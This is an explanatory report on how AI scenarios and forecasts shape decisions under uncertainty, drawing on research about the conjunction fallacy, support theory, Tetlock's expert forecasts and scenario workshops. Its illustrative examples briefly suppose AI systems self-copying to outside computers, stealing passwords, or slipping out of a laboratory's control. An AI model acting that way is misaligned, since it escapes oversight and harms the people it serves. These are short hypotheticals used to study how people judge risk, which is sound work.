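# How scenarios and stories about advanced AI affect decisions under uncertainty

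## What is a scenario, and how does it differ from a forecast?

A scenario is a connected account of one way the future could unfold, with or without a probability attached. A forecast is a statement of how likely something is, usually by a date, and anyone can later score it against what happened. People making decisions about advanced AI encounter both, and the scenarios include month-by-month paths to catastrophe, descriptions of abundance, and sets of alternative futures for planning exercises. Psychologists and planners have studied how such accounts affect judgement, though mostly with readers who have no power over AI.

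Take the claim that AI systems will soon do most of the work of AI research. An adviser could put it to a minister, or to the board of an AI laboratory, in any of these ways (the numbers and events are fictional):

- There is a 40 percent chance that by the end of 2029 AI systems will do more than half of the research at the leading AI company, with people only supervising.
- In March 2028 a laboratory lets its newest model choose which experiments to run. By June its managers have stopped reading most of the results. A rival follows in September. A security official asks both firms to wait, and neither does.
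- Models take over research by 2029 and progress speeds up sharply; or they write nearly all the code while people still choose the problems, and progress keeps its present pace; or an accident in 2028 leads governments to halt the largest training runs.

The minister can use the percentage to rank this risk against others, and the board can weigh it against the price of a precaution, but the percentage doesn't show either of them whether a given action would change the risk. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and the human authors checked, gives this as one reason decision-makers have underused forecasts. It recommends conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment or diplomatic policy.

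The story contains points where somebody could step in, most obviously the official's request. It doesn't indicate how likely the sequence is or what else might happen. The minister can test a plan against the set of three scenarios, for example by asking whether a duty to report automated research would help in all of them. But the set doesn't include how likely each scenario is or list the futures that the adviser left out.

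A forecast that gives a probability can be scored once the outcome is known, and the scores accumulate into a track record. A scenario without a probability cannot be scored this way. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question in mathematics, by 2040 at 81 percent, and another quarter put it at 30 percent. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If AI solves one of the problems by 2040, the first group scores (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.04 and the second scores (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49. If it does not, they score 0.81² ≈ 0.66 and 0.30² = 0.09. One event is not enough to judge whose probabilities are reliable in general.

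The three versions also differ in *vividness*, meaning how concrete, detailed and easy to picture a described event is. The story is the most vivid. Vividness is separate from *framing*, which is the choice of what to stress when presenting a question, such as danger, benefit or competition. The story above is framed as competition. An adviser who ended it with a new cancer drug instead would change its framing but not its underlying claim about research.

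The wording of a question affects even specialists' forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2047, but the full automation of labour only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues treat this 69-year gap as a framing effect, which seems to overstate the role of wording, since full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines. A better measure of the effect of wording is their finding that different framings of a single definition move the estimates by 10 to 15 years.

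Forecasting works best where past cases supply the probabilities, as years of claims do for a car insurer. Under *deep uncertainty*, people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the model that links actions to results. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also includes disagreement over how to value the outcomes. One adviser might then give an outcome a 40 percent chance and another 5 percent, and both estimates may be defensible. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that in such cases predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

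### What will, could and should happen

Scholars have never agreed on what "scenario" covers. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) traces complaints about this back to at least 1991. The most useful classification for this report comes from *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006), which groups scenarios by what the user wants to know.

A predictive scenario is an attempt to describe what will happen. AI 2027, a detailed story of rapid AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is closest to this type, and Sarma and colleagues list it among timeline forecasts. An exploratory scenario describes what could happen and is usually one of a set. A normative scenario starts from a target and describes how to reach it. When the target is avoiding an existential catastrophe, Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, calls such scenarios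 "theories of victory".

Börjeson and colleagues count predictions as scenarios because practitioners use the word that way, though they acknowledge that some early scenario writers would have refused to do so. With such a broad usage, a reader can mistake a story for a prediction when the writer meant it as one possibility among many.

### From nuclear war to oil

The scenario method came out of American defence planning. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) traces it to RAND in the 1950s, where the strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann separated two problems that analysts had been treating as one. "Statistical uncertainty" concerns random fluctuation and can be handled with mathematics. "Real uncertainty" arises because people bring different assumptions and objectives. Kahn and Mann's example was how differently people value civilian and military lives,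 or friendly and enemy ones, which no computer could settle.

Game theory and probabilistic forecasts had neglected the settings in which future weapons and strategies might be used, so from the late 1950s RAND analysts wrote scenarios to supply plausible ones. Kahn later wanted scenarios to show, step by step, how a situation might come about and what each actor could do at each step to prevent, divert or help it. He left RAND in 1961, co-founded the Hudson Institute, and was selling the technique to corporations by the end of the 1960s.

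The most famous user of scenarios was the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. Pierre Wack, who ran its planning team, describes the work in *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985). An early trial in France combined two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's oil policy, into four possible futures, but these didn't help anyone make decisions. A later set for the whole group covered a respectable range of futures, but top managers couldn't use it either.

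So the team began to study what the oil-producing countries wanted. Saudi Arabia, for instance, could not usefully spend all the income it would earn by pumping as much oil as the companies were counting on. In September 1972 the planners presented six scenarios in two families. The first family explored a disruption of supply. The second assumed that enough oil would be available, and was meant to make that assumption look absurd. One scenario in the second family required what the team called three miracles: large finds in every oil province at once, producers content to empty their fields as customers wished, and no crisis that called for spare capacity.

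Managers were impressed, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard. Wack concluded that the planners had to change the "mental model" with which managers interpreted their business, rather than aim for a good document, or the scenarios would run off "like water on a stone".

Shell's scenarios contained a firm forecast, by Wack's own account, although Harvard Business Review (2013) repeats the usual lesson that scenario planning in Shell's style was never really about predicting the future. The team separated "predetermined elements" from true uncertainties. By 1973 it had classed a steep rise in oil prices as predetermined and discarded the scenarios without one. It was still uncertain when the rise would come, how large it would be and how the players would react. The 1972 scenarios had timed the disruption for 1975,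 but it came in the autumn of 1973.

It is harder to say whether the scenarios helped Shell. Fosbrook questions whether they directly improved strategy or profits, and credits much of the method's fame to a business press with an interest in selling it. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art of re-perceiving*, found little later empirical research on Wack's contribution. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that Shell's later scenarios had far more impact because senior leaders felt more ownership of them, even if the scenarios were less brilliant. They also write that the practice became established only after Shell trained people and redesigned its planning system. If so, a good part of the effect came from how Shell organised its use of the scenarios.

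### Why AI invites scenarios

A careful forecaster starts from a base rate, the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way. Convergence Analysis points out that no similar cases exist for many questions about catastrophic AI risk, such as whether humanity will come safely through the arrival of transformative AI.

The record on easier questions is mixed. One analysis found that forecasters of AI progress in a 2019 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus narrowly beat chance. Another analysis, of different AI questions, found better results but also found that such questions tend to be harder than most. Expertise does not resolve the uncertainty either. The Forecasting Research Institute had AI specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists with strong forecasting records) debate existential risks for months, with incentives to persuade each other, but the two groups'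 views on AI did not converge.

Time is also short. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most valuable work) moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Some laboratory leaders expect it in one to four years. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the most consequential decisions may have to be made before there is evidence to settle the disputes. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly argues that public bodies cannot base their governance on a single forecast through 2030.

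In its case for scenario planning, Convergence Analysis argues that if forecasts are unreliable, a planner should look for strategies that work in several plausible futures, because those depend less on getting the odds right. If a strategy works in some futures and fails in others, the planner has at least learned which question is worth forecasting.

Combining three possible dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe gives nine scenarios. The combinations matter because a planner who generally prefers a late AGI might prefer an early one if safety turned out to be easy. But the number of combinations grows quickly with more variables. One paper on European competition law reached 486 with a handful of variables. Another, with 14 variables, reached 15,116,544 and used a computer and expert forecasts to reduce them to four, even though the weakness of such forecasts was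 the reason for using scenarios.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) cut its grid by judgement instead. For a set of AI futures aimed at policymakers, it chose nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. That makes 2⁹ = 512 combinations, which staff reduced to about ten storylines and then revised with outside experts. CFG decided not to attach likelihoods, so that readers would take each future seriously. It left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows. CFG says it did so because misuse matters more to policy and the set had to stay small, not because such futures are unlikely. A minister who sees only the finished stories could easily infer that CFG thought them unlikely.

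The weakness of forecasts does not show that scenarios are any better. Convergence Analysis itself grants that when no strategy works in every scenario, someone has to judge which futures are more likely. Sarma and colleagues propose that planners use forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools", much as defence ministries prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. This is sensible for deciding which contingencies to list, but it helps less when the list has ten and the budget covers only three. Planners then need some rough estimate of probability.

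*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that AI scenarios are underused because nobody turns them into statements of what a government must be able to do. It recommends planning for the range of possible futures instead of the most likely one, and criticizes the British government's *AI Scenarios 2030* for exploring possible worlds without focusing on the capabilities they would require.

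### Belief, confidence and action

A story can change what people believe, how sure they are and what they do, and each can change without the others. Suppose a board member expects automated AI research around 2032, give or take a decade. After reading a scenario, she may move her estimate to 2029, which is a change in belief. She may keep 2032 but narrow her range to two years either side, which is a change in confidence. Or she may keep both the estimate and the range but vote to double the security budget.

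Shell's 1972 scenarios persuaded their audience but left most of the company's conduct unchanged. Forecasts can change conduct too. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's Law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady pace, which the industry adopted as a planning target and so helped make true.

Experiments usually measure action indirectly, by asking people which policy they support, and respondents face no consequences for their answers. War games are somewhat closer to real decisions, though recommending a policy in a game is still very different from making a decision in office. In exercises in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they believed they had.

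Who took part matters just as much. Members of the public and students are the easiest to recruit, and most of them will never have to act on what they read. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) analysed short stories about harm from generative AI in the news, written by 119 residents of the European Union, including news consumers, content creators and technology developers. The study is good evidence of what such people can imagine, but it did not test how the stories affect readers and did not set out to study officials.

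The AI researchers know the subject, yet their answers shifted by a decade or more depending on the framing, so a finding about framing in the general public probably applies to specialists to some degree. Officials and laboratory executives are the hardest to study. Their staff bring them rival accounts, they may have information that others lack, and they are accountable for mistakes in both directions. Those differences could make a good story less persuasive to them, or more persuasive if their staff have all read the same one.

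## Why does a detailed story make a future seem more likely?

A scenario becomes less probable with every detail its writer adds, because each detail is one more thing that has to come true. This is the *conjunction rule*, which is that two events together can't be more likely than either one alone (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). For example, every future in which a laboratory automates its research and a rival copies it is also a future in which the laboratory automates its research. The rule holds even if the first event helps to cause the second.

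For a chain of events, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps, each judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose a scenario about AI has eight steps, and a reader gives each an 80 percent chance given the last:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17

If a story has eight steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening given the steps before it, the whole story has a chance of about 17 percent. It is already less likely than not by the fourth step (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Each step would need a chance of about 92 percent for the whole story to have even odds. Yet the reader finds nothing to object to along the way, because each step is probably true if the previous ones were. Month-by-month scenarios such as AI 2027 contain many more than eight steps.

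Most people judge how probable a story is by how plausible it seems, meaning how well its parts fit together, instead of multiplying the probabilities of those parts. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) gives a military example in which people might think a war with China that starts with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause.

The classic demonstrations are in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Their best-known problem describes Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice as a student. Most participants ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller", and so did 85 percent of a group of doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced courses in probability. When the researchers described Linda only as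 a 31-year-old woman, almost no one ranked the longer statement higher. People were judging how well each statement matched the description, and adding feminism improved the match.

A causal link between two facts, like a matching description, can make the two together seem more likely than one alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a Mr. F., picked at random from a health survey, was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the second option. In another version, which paired Mr. F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr. G., the error rate fell to 29 percent. The probabilities of the separate facts were the same in both versions, so the difference came from the connection between age and heart disease. Scenario writers spend much of their effort on causal connections like this one.

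### A test on professional forecasters

Students have little practice with scenarios, so in July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman also questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work.

One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some time in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland in the same year. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more. On average, people judged the more specific event more than three times as likely, at 0.47 percent compared with 0.14 percent for the suspension alone. These averages are geometric means, which limit the pull of a few very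 high answers.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people find it easier to judge the probability of an effect given its cause than the probability of both together. A forecaster who reads about the invasion thinks that Washington would probably break off relations if it happened. That raises the forecaster's estimate that both events will happen, which should also account for the small chance of an invasion.

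The effect was smaller for a pair of questions about oil. The forecasters gave a probability of 0.22 percent to a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36 percent to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that anyone who imagines such a fall thinks of a price rise anyway, so mentioning it adds little. They also found that adding a motive can make a crime seem more likely. One group of students ranked the possibility that a suspect "killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" as more likely than another group ranked the killing with no motive given. Across several such problems, a motive raised the judged probability when it explained the act well, seemed fairly likely in itself and did not come to mind unprompted.

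The Istanbul result shows that professional experience doesn't remove the error, though it is a poor guide to the size of the error among people who advise a ministry on AI. The forecasters resemble such advisers more closely than students do, but their estimates were all under one percent, where a threefold increase is a third of a percentage point. An estimate that starts at 40 percent can't triple. The forecasters also had no stake in their answers.

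Researchers also disagree about how deep the error goes. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such biases disappear when the question is about frequencies instead of probabilities, and Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, treats the conjunction error as one of the three main test cases. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found a large effect of this kind. When students were asked what percentage of surveyed men had had heart attacks, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65 percent gave the second group the higher figure. When the questions asked how many men out of 100, only 25 percent did. An adviser could use this by asking a board to picture 100 futures that start from today's position and say in how many the laboratory automates its research, then in how many of those the rival follows.

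Another objection is that people may take "probable" to mean "believable". Tversky and Kahneman tested this by having people bet on sequences of colours rolled with a die, without using the word "probable". Some participants could win money. Most still bet on a longer sequence that contained a shorter one they could have chosen. Misunderstanding the word may therefore explain some of the answers about Linda, but it can't fully explain the error.

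### Imagining an outcome and explaining it

In all of these experiments, the researchers supplied the detail. In a second group of experiments, participants supplied it themselves by picturing an event or working out how it might happen, which is closer to what happens in a scenario workshop.

Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher than those who imagined Ford winning did, although nobody had received any news about the race.

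Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), in *Self-Relevant Scenarios as Mediators of Likelihood Estimates and Compliance*, found the same for events in people's own lives, such as being arrested or winning a contest. They also told some residents of Tempe, Arizona, about the advantages of cable television and asked others to picture themselves enjoying those advantages. When the cable company later offered the service, about 47 percent of those who had pictured it subscribed, compared with about 20 percent of those who had only heard about it. This is rare evidence that imagining changes what people do as well as what they say, but subscribing to cable television is cheap, pleasant and easy to cancel, unlike a decision to halt a training run.

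Later experiments found that imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues had students imagine catching an invented illness. This made the illness seem more likely when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. If this holds for AI, detail would make a scenario in which a model steals passwords seem more likely. It might have the opposite effect on a scenario in which institutions slowly lose control of their own decisions, because readers struggle to picture that.

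Levi and Pryor (1987) used the first 1984 debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale to separate the effect of imagining an outcome from the effect of reasons for it. Reasons why a candidate would win shifted people's predictions, but imagining the victory without reasons did not. This conflicts with a simple reading of Carroll's result and suggests that explaining why an outcome would happen matters more than picturing it.

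The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed this work in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a mechanism that fits both findings. To explain or imagine an event, people have to assume temporarily that it is true. While they assume this, they interpret ambiguous facts as support for the event and look for more facts that fit. They then drop the assumption but keep the evidence they selected. Scoblic and Tetlock describe the same habit among intelligence analysts, who are more likely to notice signs of a scenario once they have envisioned it.

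Most participants in this research were students or ordinary residents, and psychologists of the time used small samples and didn't register their analyses in advance, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Koehler's account also suggests that having people explain a competing outcome with the same care could counter the effect. Separate experiments have examined whether such exercises make planners more or less confident.

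### When the parts add up to more than the whole

*Subadditivity* means giving the separate parts of a possibility more total probability than the whole. Amos Tversky and Koehler accounted for it in *Support Theory* (1994). They started from the idea that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can receive different judgements. Each description has some amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A against an alternative B is then A's share of the total:

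P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The theory also assumes that when somebody "unpacks" a description into its parts, its support stays the same or grows, because the parts remind people of evidence they had overlooked. In one of the experiments, Stanford students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes at 58 percent on average. Students who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73 percent.

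Suppose a board considers four AI futures and gives each one 3 units of support when someone describes it in full. Together, any three of them should have 9 units. But when the board concentrates on one future, it groups the other three as "something else happens" and gives that vague option only 6 units. The board therefore gives the future in focus a probability of 3 / (3 + 6), or 33 percent. It does the same for each of the others, so the four probabilities add up to 133 percent.

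When people weigh only two possibilities, a detailed description of one can make it seem more likely while the total stays at 100 percent. If A has 3 units of support and B has 7, A gets 30 percent and B gets 70. An adviser who describes A in detail may raise its support to 4.5, which moves A to 4.5 / 11.5, or 39 percent, and lowers B to 61. A minister who hears a long story about an AI takeover and a single sentence about the alternative may not notice this shift, because the two probabilities still add up. If the adviser described B equally well and its support also rose by half, to 10.5, A would return to 30 percent.

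### Tetlock's experts on Canada and Japan

The most relevant test of this on experts was run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 people whose professions included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) put the total at 82,361 in their *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. Tetlock placed the experts on a scale borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, which runs from "hedgehogs", who interpret the world through one big theory, to "foxes", who draw on many ideas and tolerate ambiguity. Foxes usually made better forecasts.

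In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock discusses scenario consultants, who promise to cure overconfidence by having clients imagine a wider range of futures. He had some of his experts do such exercises, one on whether Canada would break up and one on the Japanese economy.

The Canadian exercise took place around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec. Collins describes the procedure in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The experts first answered the simple question, and their probabilities added up to 1.0, as they should. They then gave a probability to each branch of a more detailed set of possible futures, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. These probabilities added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for the foxes.

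In a January 2006 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes Tetlock's account of what goes wrong. An expert starts with the abstract idea of Canada's disintegration, then imagines increasingly specific scenarios, such as the Maritimes staying attached to Ontario while Alberta explores ties with the United States. Each scenario is vivid and plausible, and the expert finds it harder to keep the other possibilities in mind. Support theory describes the same effect, in which the remaining possibilities blur together, and here it occurs in people who knew the subject well.

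According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists inflated their estimates more than people judging topics outside their field. Estimates rose more for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity, and more detail made the inflation worse. Caplan reports that foxes working on their own specialty were the most susceptible, probably because specialists know more details to add to each scenario and foxes are more willing to use them. Hedgehogs dismissed most of the scenarios, so their probabilities added up to something closer to 1.

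The same openness appears in judgements about the past. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found that experts with strong theories and a preference for settled explanations were more likely to reject the idea that history had nearly gone another way. LeCompte notes that when Tetlock had experts imagine alternative histories in detail, the probabilities they assigned again added up to well over 100 percent, and the foxes' totals rose most.

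Any organisation whose work is to think about AI will want open-minded specialists on its staff because they tend to forecast better, but long scenario exercises seem most likely to mislead these same people. Tetlock's experts were advisers and commentators, so his finding applies more directly to the people who brief ministers and boards than to the ministers and boards themselves.

### Bringing the total back to 100 percent

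Dividing each probability by the total makes them add up to 1. If an expert's probabilities add up to 1.58 and one future has 40 percent, its corrected probability is 0.40 / 1.58, or about 25 percent. With the foxes' total of 2.09, the same 40 percent becomes about 19 percent.

Dividing makes the numbers consistent, but it doesn't undo the distortion, because some futures gained more than others. Take an invented expert who starts with a 70 percent chance that Canada stays together and 30 percent that it breaks up. The exercise splits the break-up into four paths, and she finds each of them worth 22 percent:

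| | Before the exercise | After it | Divided by 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Canada breaks up (four paths) | 30% | 88% | 56% |
| Total | 100% | 158% | 100% |

Her final figures are consistent, and she now expects the country to break up. Her forecast changed only because she pictured a breakup four times and the other outcome once.

Something like this appears to have happened to the foxes. After the exercise, Tetlock asked the experts to make their probabilities add up to one, and Collins reports that the foxes did not return to their original forecasts. Their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs. LeCompte adds that the hedgehogs mostly went back to their earlier forecasts when they saw the inconsistency. Canada stayed together, so anyone who had raised the odds of a break-up scored worse. But Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995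 by only about one percentage point, so it was reasonable for an expert to take the possibility seriously. LeCompte calls the evidence of lower accuracy limited, which seems right for exercises on two countries. The finding that the experts' probabilities added up to more than one is firmer, because it doesn't depend on how history turned out.

The expert in the table would do better to keep her 30 percent as a ceiling and divide it among the four paths, giving each 7.5 percent if she finds them equally likely. She can raise the ceiling if she thinks it was too low, but she should be able to name what she learned that justifies the change.

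Training may help too. During tournaments that the American intelligence community sponsored over four years, Chang, Chen and colleagues (*Developing expert political judgment*, 2016) gave some forecasters less than an hour of instruction in avoiding common biases. The trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11 percent better than a control group's. They were forecasting well-defined geopolitical events, and it is quite uncertain whether training would help as much with a ten-year scenario about AI.

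### When a story should raise the estimate

The story about Poland may have improved the forecasts in the Istanbul experiment rather than distorted them. No forecaster there saw both questions, so no individual broke the conjunction rule. Those who read about Poland were reminded of a believable route to a diplomatic rupture, and the others may not have thought of it. If so, the 0.47 percent from those who read about Poland could be the more sensible estimate, and the others' 0.14 percent could be too low. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which one is wrong.

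People can underestimate possibilities they haven't been shown. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, with a last branch for all other problems. People who saw the full diagram put about 8 percent of failures in that branch. Another group saw a diagram with several major causes removed, which should have raised the figure to about 47 percent, but they put only 14 percent there. Experienced mechanics also gave the missing causes too little weight. An official who has never considered how a model could copy itself to outside computers is in a similar position, and a scenario that spells out the steps can correct an estimate that was too low.

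An outcome can also be likely even when every story that leads to it is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warn that judging by scenarios biases people towards expecting a plan to succeed, because success is one connected story while failure can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose the eight steps in the earlier example are a laboratory's plan for keeping its models under control, and each still has an 80 percent chance of success if the one before it succeeds. The plan works 17 percent of the time and fails 83 percent of the time. Yet the most likely single story of failure, in which the first step goes wrong, has a chance of only 20 percent, and the story in which only the eighth step fails has a chance of about 4 percent. A critic who correctly judged each of these stories improbable could still wrongly conclude that the plan would probably work.

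This argument supports both people who warn of catastrophe and people who expect none. A detailed path to disaster may be one of dozens, in which case refuting it leaves most of the danger in place. But every step in that path also has to happen, and any of them could fail. The conjunction rule limits how likely the story can be, while requiring only that the outcome be at least as likely as the story. The probability of the outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the separate paths to it, provided the paths don't overlap. Ten scenarios for the same accident at 5 percent each add up to 50 percent if no two can happen together, but to much less if they are ten versions of one scenario with different names and dates.

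A detail should change a reader's mind only if it tells her something new. If a board member already knew that rival laboratories copy one another, a scenario in which a rival follows in September gives her no reason to change her view. She does have a reason if she learns from the scenario that a safeguard depends on one supplier, and that sentence alone would have been enough. Tversky and Kahneman found that causes were most persuasive when they were plausible and did not come to mind unprompted. Useful information has the same two qualities, so a reader can't tell from feeling persuaded whether she has learned something useful or only read a persuasive story.

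A reader can check whether a scenario has taught her something by writing down her probability for the bare outcome before she reads, and then asking for an equally detailed account of how the outcome fails to happen. If her estimate is still higher than the one she wrote down after she has read both accounts, she has probably learned something. The opposing account matters most when someone else chose the scenarios. CFG's set, for example, left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, and support theory predicts that readers of the set will give such futures too little weight.

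Tschoegl and Armstrong suggest another way to get a range of views, based on Tschoegl's six years as an economic forecaster in Tokyo. His clients collected opinions from several people who each believed their own forecast, instead of asking one person to imagine every possibility. As a rule of thumb, the two reviewers propose talking to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog, and averaging their views. Nobody has tested this method on AI, but it doesn't require foxes to do the exercise that confused them in Tetlock's study.

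## Do scenarios make decision-makers more or less sure of themselves?

Scenario planners have long promised that considering several scenarios will correct overconfidence. A manager who has worked through four different futures should find it harder to treat her own forecast as settled. By 1981, 38 percent of the thousand largest American firms reported using scenarios, according to a survey cited in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). Tetlock's exercise on Canada gives some reason to doubt that scenarios reduce overconfidence, but it tested whether experts' probabilities were consistent, and people can be inconsistent without being overconfident.

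Overconfidence means being surer than the evidence justifies. Researchers often measure it by asking people for a best guess and a range that should contain the true answer with 90 percent probability. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A well-calibrated person's 90 percent ranges contain the answer nine times out of ten, but most people give ranges that are too narrow. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky once gave a 90 percent chance that AI would match human abilities between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) quotes him later calling this "complete gibberish" because he could no longer see where he had got such precise numbers.

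### Experiments with students

Phadnis and colleagues reviewed the research and found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all of them on students. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities relevant to a strategic issue they chose, such as a firm's profit margin or market share. The students gave a best guess and a 90 percent range for each quantity, worked through a scenario exercise and then answered again. Their ranges widened, as expected, which means they had become less sure of their forecasts. But Schoemaker had no control group, so some of the widening may have come from thinking about the question twice.

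Schoemaker suggested that scenarios work through the conjunction error, which leads readers to widen their range of estimates to include an extreme outcome they have read about in detail. Suppose a board member is 90 percent sure that automated AI research will arrive between 2029 and 2036. She reads one story in which it arrives in 2027 and another in which it arrives in 2050, finds both believable, and widens her range. If her original range was too narrow, the conjunction error has partly offset her overconfidence.

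This idea is clever but has little support so far. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) report that their own experiment failed to reproduce Schoemaker's finding, and that Phadnis and colleagues didn't reproduce it either. Schoemaker objected that his 1993 paper had never tested the conjunction error directly. In a published reply, Derbyshire and colleagues accepted this and stressed that no single experiment can settle the matter. The result from Phadnis and colleagues is also weak evidence against Schoemaker, because they measured how sure people were of a recommendation, which can stay the same while ranges widen.

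In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two scenarios or, in the control group, none. They then forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate or the world's population over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made people more confident in their forecasts. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

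The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Schoemaker measured the width of people's ranges, while the later study found the extra confidence in people's ratings of how confident they felt. Kuhn and Sniezek treated uncertainty about the answer separately, and found that it did vary with the number and type of scenarios. A minister could therefore read two scenarios, widen her range for the arrival of AGI from ten years to twenty, and still feel surer of her view because she now has reasons for it. She would plan better with the wider range, but might not ask for a second opinion because she feels surer.

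In the remaining student experiment, from 2013, Meissner and Wulf studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described differently. Students who used scenarios showed less of this bias. Such a reduction would be valuable in AI policy, where one briefing can present a pause as a safeguard and another can present it as an advantage for a rival. The students also reported making better decisions, but that result is less convincing because they were judging their own decisions.

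### Three workshops with freight experts

Phadnis and colleagues studied this question in one-day workshops where people judged real investments. The hosts were three American bodies that plan freight transport: a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency. Each wanted advice on investments for the next 30 years. They invited people who knew the region, typically owners and chief executives of haulage and consulting firms, transport executives from large companies, and managers from government planning agencies. The hosts told participants that their answers would inform the agency's plans.

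A few days before each of the first two workshops, every expert recommended for or against each of 15 or 16 proposed investments and stated how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping a similar mix of shippers, carriers and planners in every group, and sent out a brochure describing it. At the workshop, the groups met separately. They watched a video about their scenario, discussed what the region would need in it, and used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments and veto any they considered wasteful. Each expert then answered the original questions again.

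After lunch everyone watched the videos for all the scenarios. Each group explained its choices to the others, and together they looked for investments that would be useful in most scenarios and wasteful in none. Then the experts answered the questions a third time. The researchers had no control group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone they had invited.

By the end of the day, 55 percent of the judgements at the state department and about 70 percent of those at the port had changed. Yet average confidence at the port was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is certainty. At the state department, experts were "highly certain" of 158 of 343 judgements at the start and 157 at the end.

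These percentages overstate how many experts changed their minds, because an expert who still favoured a new rail line but moved one step on the confidence scale counted as having changed her judgement. Some people would move that far just by answering the same question a week later, and without a control group nobody can tell how many. The overall balance of advice changed much less. At the state department, the share of judgements supporting the investments fell from 80 percent to 73 percent.

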